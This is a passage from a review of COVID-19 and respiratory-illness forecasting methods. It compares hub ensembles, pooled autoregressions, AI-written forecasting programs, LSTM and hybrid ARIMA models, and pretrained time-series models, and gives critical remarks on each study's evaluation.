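| COVIDhub-baseline | Repeats last week | 1.00 | 88% |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | Compartmental | 1.05 | 63% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Compartmental | 1.37 | 31% |

The models here most similar to SARIMA are CMU-TimeSeries, which is autoregressive, and CEID-Walk, a random walk with simple handling of outliers. CMU-TimeSeries had 22% less error than the baseline. It was clearly less accurate than the best compartmental model and much more accurate than the worst ones. Compartmental models differed in accuracy from each other more than the typical one differed from a statistical model, so a model's type is a poor guide to its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of model matters more than tuning, but choosing only the type of model is not enough.

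The comparison with SARIMA is only indirect. The hub scored weekly totals, which have no weekday pattern for a seasonal term to capture. Nearly all the models, including CMU-TimeSeries, also used case counts to forecast deaths, which a SARIMA model of deaths alone does not. Using data beyond cases, hospitalisations and deaths did not guarantee accuracy. Of the seven individual models with a relative WIS of 0.75 or less, four used other sources, such as mobility or demographic data, and three did not.

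The ensemble's main advantage was consistency. It ranked first for a given state and week less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Nine of the other models had a relative WIS of 1 or more, so a department that picked a single model in advance could easily have done worse than if it had forecast the same number of deaths as the week before.

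### How accuracy falls with the horizon

Across the hub's models, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at that horizon were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week.

The baseline deteriorated faster than the better models:

| Average WIS | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
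| Baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Best model at that horizon | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Number of models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |

The best score was 30% below the baseline's for forecasts one week ahead and 43% below it for forecasts four weeks ahead. For next week's deaths, most models were no better than repeating last week's number. A more elaborate model is therefore mainly useful for forecasting the later weeks, where its absolute errors are also largest.

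Even the ensemble missed turning points. It tended to forecast too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling, much like the SARIMA model in the lockdown example. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. Damping forecasts before a peak, as Gibson and colleagues did, addresses only the tendency to forecast too many deaths while they are falling.

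These results may also be too optimistic for cases and hospital admissions, because rising cases give advance notice of deaths.

### A pooled autoregression in the 2024/25 season

According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, the agency's forecasting centre now coordinates the hub and combines teams' forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions. Teams forecast weekly admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three, with 23 quantiles for each forecast.

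A simple autoregression called UMASS-ar6_pooled was among the best individual entries in the 2024/25 season, as Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, report. They quote its documentation, which describes a model with six autoregressive terms, fitted after taking the fourth root of the data. Like the autoregression in *Flusion*, it shares its coefficients across locations but gives each its own error variance. If $y_{i,t}$ is the number of admissions in location $i$ in week $t$, the model without any constant is

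$$z_{i,t}=\phi_1z_{i,t-1}+\dots+\phi_6z_{i,t-6}+e_{i,t},\qquad z_{i,t}=y_{i,t}^{1/4}$$

where $e_{i,t}$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$. Separate models for 52 locations would need 312 autoregressive coefficients, whereas this one needs six.

The fourth root compresses large counts even more than the square root does, turning 16, 81 and 256 into 2, 3 and 4. Separate variances for each state give noisier states wider intervals. If the median forecast for two states is 256 admissions, and the error on the transformed scale has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other, their 95% intervals run from about 170 to 372 and from about 107 to 524.

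| | UMASS-ar6_pooled | SARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Weekly | Daily |
| Past data used | Last six weeks | All earlier days, with shrinking weights |
| Differencing | None | One ordinary, one seasonal |
| Weekday pattern | None in weekly data | Seasonal terms |
| Coefficients | Same for all locations | Usually separate for each region |

The autoregression is not differenced, so if its coefficients describe a stationary series, its long-horizon forecasts gradually return to an average level, while the SARIMA forecast continues along a straight line. Near a peak, a forecast that returns to the average is often more accurate. The pooled model has no term for the time of year, so it cannot predict a winter wave before admissions begin to rise.

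The pooled six-lag model's good result shows that a short autoregression can compete with much more complex methods when it has weekly data from many places. Measuring how much pooling contributes would require fitting the same model to each state alone.

### Forecasting programs written by AI

Aygün and colleagues work at Google, and their paper is mainly about a system that writes such forecasting models itself. It searches for a good program in four steps:

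1. A language model writes a forecasting program.
2. The system runs the program and calculates its WIS on past weeks.
3. A search algorithm selects an earlier program to develop further, favouring those with good scores but also trying neglected ones.
4. The language model rewrites that program, and the system repeats the process, up to 2,000 times in each run.

For each forecasting period in 2024/25, the system chose a program based on its accuracy over the previous six weeks. Its forecasts had an average WIS of 26 over the season, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble, and were more accurate than the ensemble's in most states. This 10% reduction is substantial because few individual models had ever matched the ensemble.

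The comparison was not quite equal, because the researchers used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season. Their programs therefore had revised admissions figures that the hub's teams did not have when they submitted. The researchers acknowledge this difference but do not estimate its effect. Running the system live for a season would show how much of the 10% remains.

In a second experiment, the system rebuilt eight of the hub's models from their short documentation, and six of the new versions were more accurate than the originals. It then combined pairs of these models and tried ideas that other AI tools had proposed. Fourteen of the resulting strategies beat the ensemble, and ten of those combined two models.

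This second result is weaker than the first because it covers only three forecast dates, from 5 to 19 April 2025. The 624 forecasts made on those dates, across horizons and locations, cover only six different weeks. With dozens of strategies compared over such a short period, some would probably beat the ensemble by luck.

The two models that appeared most often in the successful combinations were UMASS-ar6_pooled and a baseline built from historical averages for the time of year. The baseline supplies the seasonal information that UMASS-ar6_pooled lacks. A SARIMA model with a yearly cycle has to account for both recent values and seasonality with one set of coefficients.

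The system will probably improve as language models do. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate influenza test, the same kind of search reached a WIS of 93.1 with that model and 72.7 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is 22% lower. These scores come from the weeks used to select the programs, so the gain on new weeks may be smaller.

### A neural network with links between states

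Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks are recurrent neural networks designed to retain information over many time steps. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (Wang, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) uses them to forecast daily hospital admissions in US states up to 28 days ahead. One part of the network uses data from the last 7 days, and another uses data from the last 28. The final forecast is the median of the forecasts from 15 networks.

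The network receives each state's own cases and admissions, along with an average of other states' admission rates, weighted by the number of Facebook friendships between the states. If three quarters of a state's friendship weight goes to a state with 2 admissions per 10,000 people and one quarter to a state with 6, the average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. Like clustering, this method uses information from related regions, but it doesn't put them into fixed groups.

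The study compares the network with the hub's forecasts in two waves, using 15 weekly forecast dates for Delta and 10 for Omicron:

| | Delta, MAE | Delta, WIS | Omicron, MAE | Omicron, WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with links between states | 44.1 | 29.3 | 65.7 | 45.2 |
| Hub ensemble, equal weights | 50.1 | 33.0 | 108.1 | 71.3 |
| Hub ensemble, weighted by past accuracy | 72.5 | 48.1 | 133.3 | 90.9 |
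| Hub baseline | 57.2 | 38.0 | 132.3 | 89.1 |

The network's WIS was 11% lower than the better ensemble's in the Delta wave and 37% lower in the Omicron wave. The network's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, compared with 69% for the ensemble's. The ensemble that gave more weight to previously accurate models did worse than the baseline in both waves, which suggests that past accuracy predicted future accuracy poorly when the epidemic changed quickly.

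The test favours the network in two ways. Wang, Ngo and colleagues scored all forecasts against seven-day averages of admissions and trained their network on such averages, while the hub asked teams for daily values. Part of each average is also already known in the first week of a forecast. This first-week advantage can't explain the network's whole lead in the Omicron wave, because the lead was largest in the third and fourth weeks.

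The choice of inputs is a more serious concern. Without the links between states, the network's MAE in the Omicron wave was 78.7, still better than the ensemble. Adding a similar measure based on other states' cases raised the MAE to 127.3, worse than the ensemble. Until late December, the version with this extra input had done about as well as the one without it, or slightly better. A forecaster at the time would have had little reason to reject it, so the published advantage depends partly on a choice that was much easier to make afterwards.

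The study did not compare its neural network with an ARIMA or SARIMA model. It shows that a neural network can do better than a combination of expert forecasts in a difficult wave, but not how much of that improvement a simpler time series model could have achieved.

### A hybrid of ARIMA and a neural network

Hybrid models are designed to combine the strengths of ARIMA and neural networks. Mahmud (2025), in *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, fits an ARIMA model to Malaysian data, trains an LSTM network to predict the model's residuals, and adds those predictions to the ARIMA forecast. The data run from 4 January to 18 September 2021, with the last 39 days reserved for testing.

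| RMSE | ARIMA | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cases | 1,603 | 1,831 | 1,582 |
| Daily recoveries | 1,994 | 2,878 | 1,993 |
| Daily deaths | 60.1 | 155.9 | 59.4 |

The hybrid's error for cases was 1.3% below ARIMA's, but a statistical test found no significant difference. For deaths, the test found a significant difference in the hybrid's favour, although its RMSE was only slightly lower than ARIMA's and its MAE was higher. The LSTM alone was the worst method in all three rows. The paper's discussion contradicts its tables by describing ARIMA as the least accurate model and the LSTM as a clear improvement.

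The ARIMA competitors were neither seasonal nor well specified. The model for cases is ARIMA(7,4,6). Its seven autoregressive terms can follow some of the weekly pattern, but four differences are far more than the one or two that daily counts normally need. The fitted coefficients also show that at least one difference was unnecessary. The moving-average factor, evaluated at $B=1$, is

$$1-1.2094-1.5335+2.1958+0.3961-1.1652+0.3167=0.0005$$

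A value of zero would mean that the factor contains $(1-B)$ and cancels one of the differences.

The model for deaths, ARIMA(0,3,2), is an even clearer case:

$$(1-B)^3y_t=(1-1.9974B+0.9996B^2)\,e_t\approx(1-B)^2e_t$$

Two of the three differences cancel almost exactly, leaving $(1-B)y_t=e_t$, the naïve forecast. This explains why the ARIMA forecast for the final week stayed at around 225 deaths a day. It also left the residuals with a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.47 in absolute value, which a simple moving-average term could have reduced.

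Adding a neural network to a poor ARIMA model therefore helped very little in this comparison. A SARIMA model with one ordinary and one seasonal difference would have been a more useful benchmark, and including a seasonal naïve forecast would have shown whether any of the three methods was worth using.

### Models trained in advance on other series

Pretrained time series models can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. Their developers train one large neural network on many series from different fields. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from Amazon with 120 million parameters. Some of its training data is synthetic, including series from random autoregressive and exponential smoothing processes, so the training data contains many series of the kind that ARIMA describes.

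Chronos-2 can also forecast several related series together. It alternates between combining information across times within a series and combining information across series at a given time. The user only specifies which series belong together. The network infers from their recent history how they are related, instead of estimating shared coefficients as pooling does.

The researchers tested Chronos-2 on influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 31 European countries, without training it on these data. They compared its forecasts from 67 dates between October 2024 and January 2026 with those of an ensemble of compartmental and statistical models from RespiCast, the European counterpart of the US hub. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as the ensemble one week ahead and significantly more accurate at longer horizons, where forecasting the countries together made it more accurate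 still.

This is encouraging for regions without their own forecasting team. The model takes about 0.8 seconds to forecast 100 series on a mid-range graphics processor, so the 600 series of a country with 300 districts would take about 5 seconds, compared with an hour for SARIMA models with fixed orders. But the test used illnesses that return every winter and for which most countries have years of data, so it does not show how well the model would have forecast a new disease in spring 2020.

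A direct comparison with ARIMA used 110 components of German consumer prices rather than epidemic data. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as automatically chosen ARIMA and exponential smoothing models when it forecast each series alone, and clearly more accurate when it forecast related products together. Its advantage over ARIMA therefore came from sharing information across series rather than from modelling each one better.

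*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained models on a wider range of diseases. It contains 40 sets of epidemic series, 21 of them on COVID-19, and compares 15 methods, including Chronos-2 and Google's pretrained model TimesFM.

The benchmark includes the naïve forecast but no ARIMA or SARIMA model, so it cannot show how pretrained models compare with either. The methods that needed training used mostly default settings, with 24 past observations as input, although the daily COVID-19 series have up to 1,542. This favours the pretrained models, which need no tuning. Their ease of use is an advantage for a health department with little time, but outperforming untuned methods would not show that they are more accurate than carefully fitted ones.

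Pretrained models may also have been trained on the test data in public benchmarks. Aygün and colleagues note that GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark, changed its definition of an untrained test in August 2025 after widespread leakage. All the series in *EpiCastBench* end by mid-2024. The risk is lower in the European test because Ansari and colleagues first described Chronos-2 in 2025, so its training data probably did not include the outcomes from early 2026.
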